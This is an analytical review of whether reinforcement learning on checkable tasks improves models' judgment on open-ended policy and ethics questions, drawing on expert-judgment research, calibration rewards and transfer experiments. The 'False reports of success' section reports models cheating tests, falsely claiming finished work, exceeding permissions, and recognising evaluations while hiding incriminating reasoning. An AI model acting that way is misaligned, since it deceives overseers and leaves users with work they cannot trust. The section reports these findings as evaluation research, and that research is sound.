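In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people practiced on an average of 103 cases. For *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 20,000 questions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote at least 166,000 graded answers, since its training took 10,400 steps with 16 answers to each question.

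More cases make weak patterns visible. Suppose a cue has a 0.1 correlation with the outcome. In a sample of n cases, chance typically produces correlations of about 1/√n. That is 0.1 for 100 cases, so a person with that much experience can't tell the real cue from a coincidence. For 20,000 cases it is 0.007, and the cue is easy to detect. According to Kahneman and Klein, people are good at learning simple, strongly valid cues but have trouble with weak ones. Extra trials should therefore help models most where human experts do badly despite having plenty of cases, as in predicting which borrowers will default.

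The relevant quantity here is the number of separate cases with known outcomes. A model may learn something about how to solve a mathematics problem from each of a thousand graded attempts at it, but a thousand forecasts of the same election share a single outcome. If 30 countries had tried a carbon tax, chance correlations of about 0.18 would be typical, however often a model studied them.

Models also seem to learn less from each trial. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. A model usually isn't told which steps in its answer were good. The advantage models get from having more trials is therefore smaller than one would expect from the raw counts, and it largely disappears where there are only a few historical cases.

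### Reasoning before answering

The two conditions apply mainly to quick intuition, while current models learn to do something closer to deliberate thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning trains the company's reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

A model that has learned to recheck its arithmetic and look for counterexamples can use these habits where no verifier exists, such as when it analyzes a budget proposal. This weakens the forecast for any judgment that consists largely of steps a careful reader could check.

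Careful reasoning can start from a biased selection of facts. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with the average price of German cars. People first asked whether it is more or less than $100,000 can be expected to give estimates about $35,000 higher than people first asked about $30,000. Estimating an average is a deliberate process, but $100,000 brings Mercedes to mind and $30,000 brings Volkswagen to mind, so the two groups average different cars.

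Something similar could happen to a model, because each step of its reasoning depends on the text before it, including how the user phrased the question. In mathematics, a bad start usually leads to a wrong answer, which the verifier rejects. In a policy analysis, every step may look sensible even if the model left out the most important consideration at the start. Longer reasoning may not correct the omission, and it may make the conclusion more persuasive.

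### Formulas against experts

People are also inconsistent. An expert may judge the same case differently the second time because of tiredness, boredom or distraction. A long line of research suggests that removing this inconsistency improves judgment even without better feedback.

This research began in 1954 with a short book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included success at college, violence and whether patients relapsed. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a review of 136 studies, mainly from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were clearly better in 63 of them and clinicians in 8, while the other 65 showed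 no real difference.

Kahneman and Klein, who summarize both reviews, caution against concluding that the clinicians were incompetent. Most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians. The formulas did better because statistical analysis can detect weak cues and a formula applies them the same way every time. The studies did not show that clinicians overlooked a highly valid cue.

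*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) contrasts two ways of combining data about a case. The clinical method relies on informal reflection and sometimes discussion, while the mechanical method follows an explicit procedure such as an equation. Although a language model runs on a computer, one that reads a patient's history and writes an opinion is arguably closer to the clinician than to the equation. Researchers typically fit such equations to recorded outcomes, and nobody has done that for most questions people put to a language model.

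### A formula built from the expert's own judgments

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) offers a better comparison for language models because he built his formulas from human judgments alone. He was thinking of people such as a psychologist at a suicide prevention center, who must estimate which callers are in danger and only occasionally learns what happened to them.

Goldberg used personality-test profiles that Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile from least to most psychotic. Without using the diagnoses, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 test scores that best reproduced each psychologist's ratings. He then compared both the psychologists' ratings and the results of these formulas with the diagnoses.

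The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases, or 86%. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. A formula that imitates a person's judgments can therefore be more accurate than that person, even if whoever builds it has no access to the right answers. This is encouraging for systems that learn by imitating people.

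The improvement was small, however. The average correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.28 to 0.31, while the best possible weighting of the scores would have reached 0.46. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation more, to 0.35, and replacing that average with a formula lowered it slightly, to 0.33.

### The lens model equation

Researchers explain these results with the lens model equation, which breaks accuracy into parts. Accuracy here means the correlation between a person's judgments and the outcomes.

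accuracy = knowledge × validity × consistency + C × √(1 − validity²) × √(1 − consistency²)

- Validity is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. It belongs to the environment, so no judge can change it.
- Knowledge is how closely the weights a person gives the cues match the best weights, measured by the correlation between the two sets of predictions.
- Consistency is how closely the person's actual judgments follow their own weights.
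- C measures any further skill that a weighted sum misses, such as noticing that two symptoms matter only in combination.

If C is zero, accuracy is the product of the first three parts. In an environment with a validity of 0.5, an expert whose knowledge is 0.9 and consistency is 0.7 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315. A formula with the same knowledge and perfect consistency would reach 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. This is more than 40% higher, and the gain comes entirely from consistency.

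Goldberg's psychologists had an average knowledge of 0.68 and a consistency of 0.77, and the validity of the test scores was 0.46. Perfect consistency added about 0.07 to the formulas' accuracy. But the psychologists had a little skill that the formulas could not capture, which added about 0.05 to their own accuracy, so the formulas' net gain was small.

Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the same quantities for 259 judgment tasks. Average accuracy was 0.55, and perfectly consistent use of the same weights would have raised it to 0.64. This gain was larger when people had no chance to learn the task, which suggests that consistency is most useful where feedback is missing. Experts were more consistent than novices, but no more accurate once the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks.

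Making judgments more consistent may help less in some professions. *Detect and Correct the Lies That Data in Medical Studies Tell*, a conference abstract on physicians' judgments, puts their consistency at 0.96 after correcting for measurement error. The size of this correction matters because it may have removed random variation in the physicians' own judgments, which is what a formula would fix.

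### What consistency can do for a language model

A language model isn't perfectly consistent either. It normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce this variation by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Damani and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of samples, and rose further when they weighted each answer by the model's stated confidence.

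This resembles Goldberg's averaging of 29 psychologists' judgments, but the psychologists had different training and made partly different mistakes, which canceled out. Answers sampled from one model come from the same parameters, so they are likely to share mistakes. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning, which also applies here, that a formula built from people's decisions will reproduce any misconception the judges share about a piece of information.

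Greater consistency makes an expert less accurate if they mostly read the cues backwards, as people can learn to do in a wicked environment. If such an expert's knowledge is −0.5, their accuracy in the environment above is −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.175. Perfect consistency lowers it to −0.25.

The equation also limits what any training can achieve. With a validity of 0.5, even a judge with perfect knowledge and consistency reaches an accuracy of only 0.5, unless there are patterns that a weighted sum misses. Some of the gap between AI performance in mathematics and in policy will therefore exist because policy is unpredictable, and that part would remain even if the training were perfect.

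### Where formulas cannot be used

Kahneman and Klein list the conditions for replacing an expert with a formula. Its designers need to be confident that they have the right variables, a reliable and measurable outcome, and a body of similar cases. The benefits have to justify the cost, and conditions must be unlikely to change in ways that make the formula obsolete.

Consumer lending meets these conditions well. A bank has many applicants, records similar facts about each, and eventually learns who defaulted. Formulas have largely replaced loan officers, and Kahneman and Klein consider the resulting decisions faster, cheaper and fairer.

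A government deciding whether to introduce the world's first tax of some kind has no similar cases, and its members may disagree about what would count as success. A moral question, such as what people owe to future generations, has no measurable outcome. Goldberg's method doesn't need outcomes to build a formula, but it does need many cases described by the same cues, and judges who are right more often than chance. He needed the diagnoses to show that his formulas were better. He argued that the same should hold where outcomes are unknown, which is reasonable for a suicide prevention center because there are facts about what happened to the callers, even if nobody records them. The argument is much weaker for ethics. Researchers can test whether a model answers philosophical questions consistently, but a consistent view may still be mistaken.

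The studies of formulas therefore suggest only that a consistent system can do better than experts, without better feedback than they had, when there are many similar cases and weak but real patterns. This counts against the forecast for routine policy work, such as predicting which families will need a service. It has little bearing on one-off decisions or on ethics.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward does not teach doubt

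Poor judgment does less damage if the judge admits to being unsure. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, is especially valuable where nobody can check the answer. Klein's weather forecasters and engineers seem to learn the limits of their skill from clear feedback. Models trained with a verifier also get clear feedback, but they don't learn the limits of their skill from it.

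The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it admits that it doesn't know. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training encourages the model to guess and gives it no reason to say that it is guessing.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting a Brier score, a measure that meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts:

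reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the model states with its answer. With the same 30% chance of being right, a model that states 90% confidence scores 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, it scores 0.51 or −0.09, for an average of +0.09.

This holds in general. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, a little algebra gives

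average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only if q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties and show that some other scoring rules lack the second. With the logarithmic score, for example, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right, and is given with 30% confidence, scores −0.31 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

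### How well calibration training works

Damani and colleagues tested this reward on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so a model had to recognize when evidence was missing. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. A model that always claims to be 90% sure and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

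| Measure | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | With Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, trained task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The figures in the middle column are about what a model would get if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer. The error would then be 0.37 with 63% of answers correct, and 0.46 with 53.9% correct. The model's confidence was also useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On the trained task, its calibration error fell, but apparently only because more of its answers were correct. On the other tasks, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

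Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tasks, the Brier term roughly halved the original error, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

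Later work found the same problem and proposes several remedies. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, grew steadily more confident, even in its wrong answers. A measure of its overconfidence on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In the same work, existing methods for improving calibration lowered accuracy, which suggests that better calibration won't always reduce accuracy as little as it did in the experiment by Damani and colleagues.

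*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that many models state nearly the same high confidence every time, which gives reinforcement learning little variation to learn from. It proposes first teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence levels, based on its own repeated attempts at each question, and this improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead takes the estimate from a separate readout that training can adjust directly, and reports gains in accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code.

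Verifier-based training therefore doesn't make overconfidence inevitable, and developers can reduce it considerably. Some commercial models already decline to answer often. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions on a multilingual test of factual knowledge and was wrong on 12.1%. This is a good sign, though the figures don't show how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

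But every calibration reward of this kind depends on whether the answer was correct. The Brier term can't be calculated for a moral question, or for a policy forecast until the outcome is known. Even the "unfamiliar" tasks in the experiment by Damani and colleagues were trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions with answer keys. Calibration on such questions may carry over to questions without a key, but an experiment that relies on answer keys can't show that it does. Overall, the evidence on confidence strengthens the forecast, because models get the least training in expressing doubt on the questions where users most need to hear it.

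### False reports of success

Overconfidence is more serious when a model can't do a task at all but reports that it has done it. Developers test for this with coding problems that have no legitimate solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own results from 2026. On these problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of its attempts. Such behavior seems to become more common as tasks get harder.

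Verifier-based training can encourage a model to cheat rather than admit failure, because an honest admission earns no more reward than a program that fails the tests. If one answer passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests, GRPO gives it the large positive advantage of a rare success. A few badly written tests could therefore teach a model to cheat, and adding more ordinary tests would not teach it to admit failure.

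Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not always. *Reward Hacking*, another summary of Anthropic's tests, gives the rate of cheating on impossible coding problems with and without such an instruction. The instruction reduced the rate from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

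More recent models do much better on at least some related tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Exceeding permissions and falsely claiming success are different behaviors, but both are ways to avoid honestly reporting failure. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor.

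These improvements show that developers can train against the problem once they can detect it. OpenAI warns in its system card that finding no failures in testing does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognize that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention incriminating information in its chain of thought, which makes a test that finds no failures harder to interpret.

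The tests work because their designers know in advance that the task is impossible. Many requests in policy and ethics may be impossible in a similar sense, such as one for a precise estimate of a reform's effects in 30 years. The honest answer may be that the evidence cannot support such an estimate. If a model gives a confident one instead, no failing test will expose it, and developers will find it much harder to train the habit away.

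## How far skill from checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones

Verifier-based training makes models better at the tasks they practice. The third premise of the forecast is that little of this improvement carries over to tasks that no program can check. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner expected AI progress over the next couple of years to depend in large part on how much carries over.

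The best evidence on how far skill carries over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones comes from experiments in which researchers train copies of one model in different ways and compare the results. Commercial models are less useful as evidence because companies seldom publish enough about their training. If a commercial model writes a good policy memo, outsiders usually can't tell whether the skill carried over from programming or came from training on thousands of memos that people had scored.

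### Measuring transfer

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. A simple measure compares it with what the same amount of direct training would achieve:

transfer = (score after training on other tasks − starting score) ÷ (score after training on the target tasks − starting score)

Suppose a model scores 20 on a test of legal reasoning. Training on law raises the score to 60, while equally long training on mathematics instead raises it to 30. Transfer from mathematics to law is then the ratio of the two gains, 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. A figure of 100% would mean mathematics training raises the score as much as law training does, and a negative figure would mean mathematics training lowers it.

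The measure requires a test that can score the target task and a way to train directly on that task. It also doesn't show how good the model is in absolute terms. If direct training hardly works either, the model can still be poor at the task even when transfer is complete.

### Mathematics against conversation

The experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this measure well. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm and number of steps, varying only the source of the prompts and the scoring method.

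The prompts were competition math problems, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering) with known answers, or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The scorer was either a verifier or a reward model, except for the chat requests, which a verifier can't score.

Yin and colleagues then tested every copy on both kinds of task. For open-ended conversation, they used AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares the model's answer to a request with an older OpenAI model's answer. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the model wins. For checkable tasks, they used MATH500, a set of 500 math problems with known answers.

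| Prompts and scorer | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| Math, verifier | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Math, reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 35.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

Math training with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, which is 45% of the 56.9-point gain from chat training with a reward model. On Arena-Hard, math training raised the score by 37.7 points, or 71% of the 52.9-point gain from chat training. So a model trained only on competition math problems became much better at conversation, though not nearly as good as one trained on conversation.

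Transfer in the other direction, from chat to math, was almost complete on MATH500. Chat training raised the score by 7.6 points and math training raised it by 8.2, so chat training produced 93% of the gain that math training did. The two trained models' scores differed by three problems out of 500, even though mathematics and statistics made up only 4.4% of the chat requests. On the much harder AIME problems, transfer fell to 61%.

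Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself recognize correct reasoning. Another likely reason is that, before this training, the model already had most of the skill that MATH500 tests. Training on only 1,000 chat requests raised its score to 76.4, so almost any training may have brought the skill out.

The design also shows why the math-trained model fell behind in conversation. Replacing the verifier with a reward model, while keeping the math problems, added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Switching from math problems to chat requests as well added another 26.9. The model mainly lacked practice on open-ended requests, and a verifier limits training chiefly by limiting which requests a model can practice on.

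Developers can use both methods, and the order seems to matter. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on math, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed. When they trained on math first and chat second, the model scored 83.2 on MATH500, their best result there for this model, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval.

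### What the 45% includes

Part of this transfer may have little to do with reasoning. A model that has only been pre-trained has not learned to answer a request and then stop. Before math training, 25.6% of the model's answers on Arena-Hard hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% afterward. A model that learns to finish its answers will win more comparisons even if its advice is no better.

The timing fits this explanation. The AlpacaEval score reached 27.2 after five of the 15 passes through the math problems, and the other ten passes added less than three points. Over those same ten passes, the chat-trained model rose from 42.4 to 61.2. Transfer measured after five passes would have been 60% instead of 45%. Training on math seems to have given the model a quick, general improvement and then very little more.

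A stricter test is to start from a model that already knows how to answer requests. Yin and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and they also repeated the main experiment on a larger Qwen model. Their scores give these figures for transfer:

| Starting model | Math to AlpacaEval | Math to Arena-Hard | Chat to MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% | 90% |
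| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% | 113% |

Doubling the size of the Qwen model changed little. With the Llama model, transfer to conversation nearly disappeared: math training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, and chat training raised it to 35.1. The Llama model comes from another company and is smaller, so its earlier instruction training may not be the only reason. (Its figure above 100% means little, since both methods improved its MATH500 score by less than four points.)

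Other features of the experiment could make transfer look too small. The chat-trained model was trained with a reward model that learned from human preferences, and the AI judge probably favors similar answers, so some of the model's lead may be skill at writing what such a judge scores highly. Longer answers don't explain the lead, because it was still 14 points on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. A second AI judge ranked the models in the same order, but the gap on Arena-Hard was half as large.

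The experiment is a limited guide to expert judgment. The models were small and answered without the extended reasoning that current commercial models use. An AI judge can pick which of two replies about hotels reads better, but it can't determine whether a housing policy would work. The results show that some skill carries over from checkable to open-ended tasks, but they don't show how much of that skill would count as judgment.

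### Why earlier experiments disagree

In 2025, researchers reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether skill from checkable tasks transfers to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on math problems alone. The copy trained with a verifier improved on all eight of their tests outside mathematics, including planning, programming and following instructions. The copy trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions also improved at mathematics, but its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

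Verifier-based training seems to do less damage than imitation because it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues found that the words it made more probable were mostly logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Imitation changed the probabilities of many words that had nothing to do with the task.

Their measure of transfer is different from the one above. It divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For four tests that need little reasoning, the average gain was about 52%, compared with 176% in mathematics, which gives a result of 29%. But this result depends heavily on one test of answering questions in conversation, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. The other three tests gained 9%, 1% and 14%, and without the conversation test the result would be about 5%. Relative gains can easily be enormous when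 the starting score is very low, so this measure can make modest transfer look large.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models with the earlier versions they were trained from. On average, the trained models scored 2.9 percentage points higher on tests in the fields they were trained on and 3.2 points lower on other tests. Results varied widely between models. One model trained on mathematics gained 5.1 points there and 1.7 elsewhere, while a coding model gained 30.1 points in coding and lost 23.3 elsewhere.

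These experiments mostly started with different kinds of model. Huan and colleagues used one fresh from pre-training, as did Yin and colleagues in their main experiment. Hu and colleagues mostly used models whose earlier versions could already follow basic instructions. Such models gained little or nothing outside the field of training, both in Hu and colleagues' experiment and in the Llama experiment. If the different starting points explain the different results, the lower figures are the better guide to what further math practice would do for a commercial model, which already follows instructions.

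### Law, finance and medicine

Hu and colleagues' tests are also closer to professional judgment than a chat benchmark is. They include legal reasoning, financial problems, medical questions and fact-checking against tables. Such tasks often require a model to interpret long documents or weigh conflicting evidence.

Because the 18 models had mixed training histories, Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on reasoning questions from other subjects. Skill transferred easily between mathematics and programming, but training on either one didn't help much with law, finance or medicine. The pattern held with a different training algorithm, a different starting model and longer training.

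Training on the less structured subjects did help with mathematics and programming. Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry between chat and mathematics. A plausible reason is that legal and financial questions often involve some logic or arithmetic, while math problems don't involve any law.

Practice in one of the less structured subjects did not transfer well to the others either. Human experts' skill transfers just as poorly between fields. The result also makes it less likely that training with a verifier for one professional field would improve a model's skill in the others.

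A model cannot learn legal rules from algebra, so a test that depends on those rules will show little transfer however well the model reasons. These results therefore don't show that models reason badly about law. Large models pick up far more law in pre-training than a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold, so they might make better use of general reasoning skill. The legal and financial questions, which had answer keys, test whether a model reads a document correctly. A lawyer has to do that before judging what a client should do about the document.

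### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 math problems, which came from the collection that Huan and colleagues had assembled. Both improved at mathematics. On many other tasks, the training moved them in opposite directions. (Gemma was already instruction-tuned and Qwen was not, so this comparison doesn't separate the starting point from the model family either.)

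In their account, a model answers a question by first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training makes the model use rewarded strategies more often, including on other questions it treats as similar. Whether this helps depends on which strategies the new questions need.

Suppose a hypothetical model facing a new kind of question derives a formula 50% of the time, checks cases one by one 30% of the time, and reasons by analogy 20% of the time. Math training has favored the first two strategies. According to the theory, training pushed to its limit removes analogy and leaves the other two in their old proportions, so the model now checks cases 37.5% of the time (30 ÷ 80). Its chance of using the right strategy therefore rises from 30% to 37.5% if the new question calls for checking cases, but falls from 20% to zero if it calls for analogy, and its success in mathematics doesn't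 reveal that drop.

Real training stops well short of that limit. Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before and after training, and counted the different strategies it used. The average fell from 3.24 strategies per question to 2.66. On one programming problem, the model used three approaches before training and only one after.

About 13% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that the untrained model had not used in its 16 attempts. Many of these strategies may have been rare rather than new, because a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time will be absent from 16 attempts 44% of the time. Making rare strategies common can still be useful. On a planning task, math training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%.

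The theory helps explain the conflicting results, but it can't yet predict how math training will affect policy analysis. To make that prediction, researchers would need to know which strategies lead to good policy advice, and they have no answer key to learn this from. Prediction is difficult even where answers exist. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to predict results up to step 350. The predictions were reliable in mathematics but much less so in programming and planning.

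If the theory is right, a narrower range of strategies could hurt open-ended work, even when the favored strategy is a good one, because many questions in policy and ethics call for looking at a problem in several ways. These experiments did not measure that effect.

### Work habits that carry over

Experiments with larger models and more realistic tasks have had more encouraging results, at least within programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In each task, the model worked on its own in a real code repository or at a command line. Its reward was the share of hidden checks its work passed, or zero if it broke a working feature.

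The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, it rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. The largest gain, on projects that take many hours, is less impressive than it sounds, because the model completed only five of 20 projects, up from one. Together, the improvements are far too large to be chance. On two of the benchmarks, the model also worked with tools and instructions it had not seen in training.

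Mehta and colleagues then read the model's work on tasks that it could do only after training. The untrained model had usually known enough about the subject but failed near the end. On DeepSWE, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the required tests. In one case, it built nearly everything in a 20-item specification but put two functions in the wrong place. In another, it assumed that a two-dimensional physics problem was one-dimensional, then tested its program against data that contained the same mistake.

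The trained model checked every item of the specification. For the physics problem, it chose a two-dimensional solution, worked backwards to the input that would produce it, and used the pair as an independent test. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than facts about particular fields. They picked these cases from successes, so they illustrate the change but don't show how often it happened.

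Habits like these would be useful to a policy analyst, who also needs to answer every part of a question and avoid testing a forecast against data that share its assumptions. Such transfer could explain why models seem to get better at office work as they get better at programming. In earlier work, the same group trained a model on office tasks that involved no programming, and its score on a difficult programming benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

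All six benchmarks were still programming tests with automatic checks. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which builds the kind of training tasks they used and so has an interest in the result. The most impressive habit, constructing an independent test, works only where such a test is possible. The model could invent a physics problem with a known solution because the equations allow it, but an analyst predicting how a country will respond to a new tax can't invent a test case whose outcome is already known.

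### Amodei's case for broad training

Nearly all of these experiments used a narrow range of training tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes this narrowness causes much of the apparent limit on transfer. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI companies build so many training environments for particular skills, such as using Slack, if their models can generalize.

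Amodei answered by comparing reinforcement learning to pre-training. GPT-1, as he remembers it, learned from a narrow body of text, largely fan fiction, and did not generalize well to other writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect performing a rough linear regression. He thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from math competitions to programming and then to many other tasks. On this view, companies build environments for particular skills to get enough variety for general skill to emerge.

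He also said that Anthropic's models already show "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." His claim deserves some weight because he sees results from training runs far larger and more varied than any that have been published. But he gave no measurements, and his company sells the models.

Amodei is slightly less sure about tasks that are hard to verify than about programming. His examples are planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. If his forecast is wrong, he expects models to do every task that can be verified and many, but not all, of those that can't. Patel objected that people don't seem to divide this way, since they are good both at tasks that give them a verifiable reward and at tasks that don't.

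The comparison with GPT-2 is better evidence for broad training in general than for broad training on checkable tasks. A large collection of web pages contains some of almost every kind of writing, so a new piece of writing usually resembles something the model has seen. But a collection of checkable tasks leaves out tasks that can't be checked, however large it grows. This gap matters less if developers also reward open-ended work, and Amodei's account includes rewards based on human preferences.

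*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, takes a view between the two positions. It accepts that models often work well on tasks they were not trained on, though less well than on those they were. It adds that more things are verifiable than people tend to assume, if each part of a task is considered separately. For instance, a housing analysis includes a budget, a summary of past studies and a reading of the law, and a program or an expert could check much of each.

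### The reply from the AI Security Institute

In response to Amodei's argument, Bowkis and colleagues say they think models' ability to write well without a verifier is poor evidence of transfer, because developers can train on readers' ratings or on a model's criticism of its own drafts. They doubt that such training would work for hard-to-supervise tasks.

The results from Yin and colleagues partly support this reply. Training on chat requests with a reward model improved conversation far more than math training did, as one would expect if usable feedback explains most of models' conversational ability. But math training also helped, even though no reader had rated the math answers. The reply is therefore right that feedback is the larger cause, but wrong if it means that transfer contributes nothing.

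The forecast depends on whether transfer alone could be enough where feedback is poor. The experiments can't settle this, because a program, an answer key or an AI judge could score every target task. Conversation is open-ended, but supervising it is easy compared with judging whether an experiment shows that an AI system is safe.

### A price in extra practice or a ceiling

*AI in 2025*, the editorial of a yearly review of AI safety research, says that generalization from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one "remains unclear even after two years of trying." It attributes that year's progress mostly to developers training on more kinds of task. That assessment is a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

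Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, was more optimistic about closely related tasks. His best guess was that a model would need 3 to 10 times as many samples if it trained on a checkable task instead of a nearby uncheckable one. His example was solving olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. If 1,000 direct comparisons would bring a model to some level of skill, it would need 3,000 to 10,000 olympiad problems to reach the same level. He cautioned that the factor would not be constant, because practice in a narrow field brings diminishing returns.

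A penalty of this size would weaken the forecast, because programs can produce checkable problems cheaply and in enormous numbers, and developers could make up for the penalty by training on more of them. Pfau's optimism is compatible with the paper he co-wrote, because comparing the clarity of two proofs is a fuzzy task that people can judge fairly well.

The results from Yin and colleagues allow a rough check for tasks that are further apart. Their model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval after training on 1,000 chat requests and 29.9 after 5,000 math problems, so each chat request was worth more than five math problems. They also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which another team had trained with a verifier on about 230,000 questions from many subjects, and it scored 30.3. If ten of those questions were worth one chat request, that training should have been worth 23,000 chat requests, and the model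 should have scored well above the 61.2 that 5,000 requests produced.

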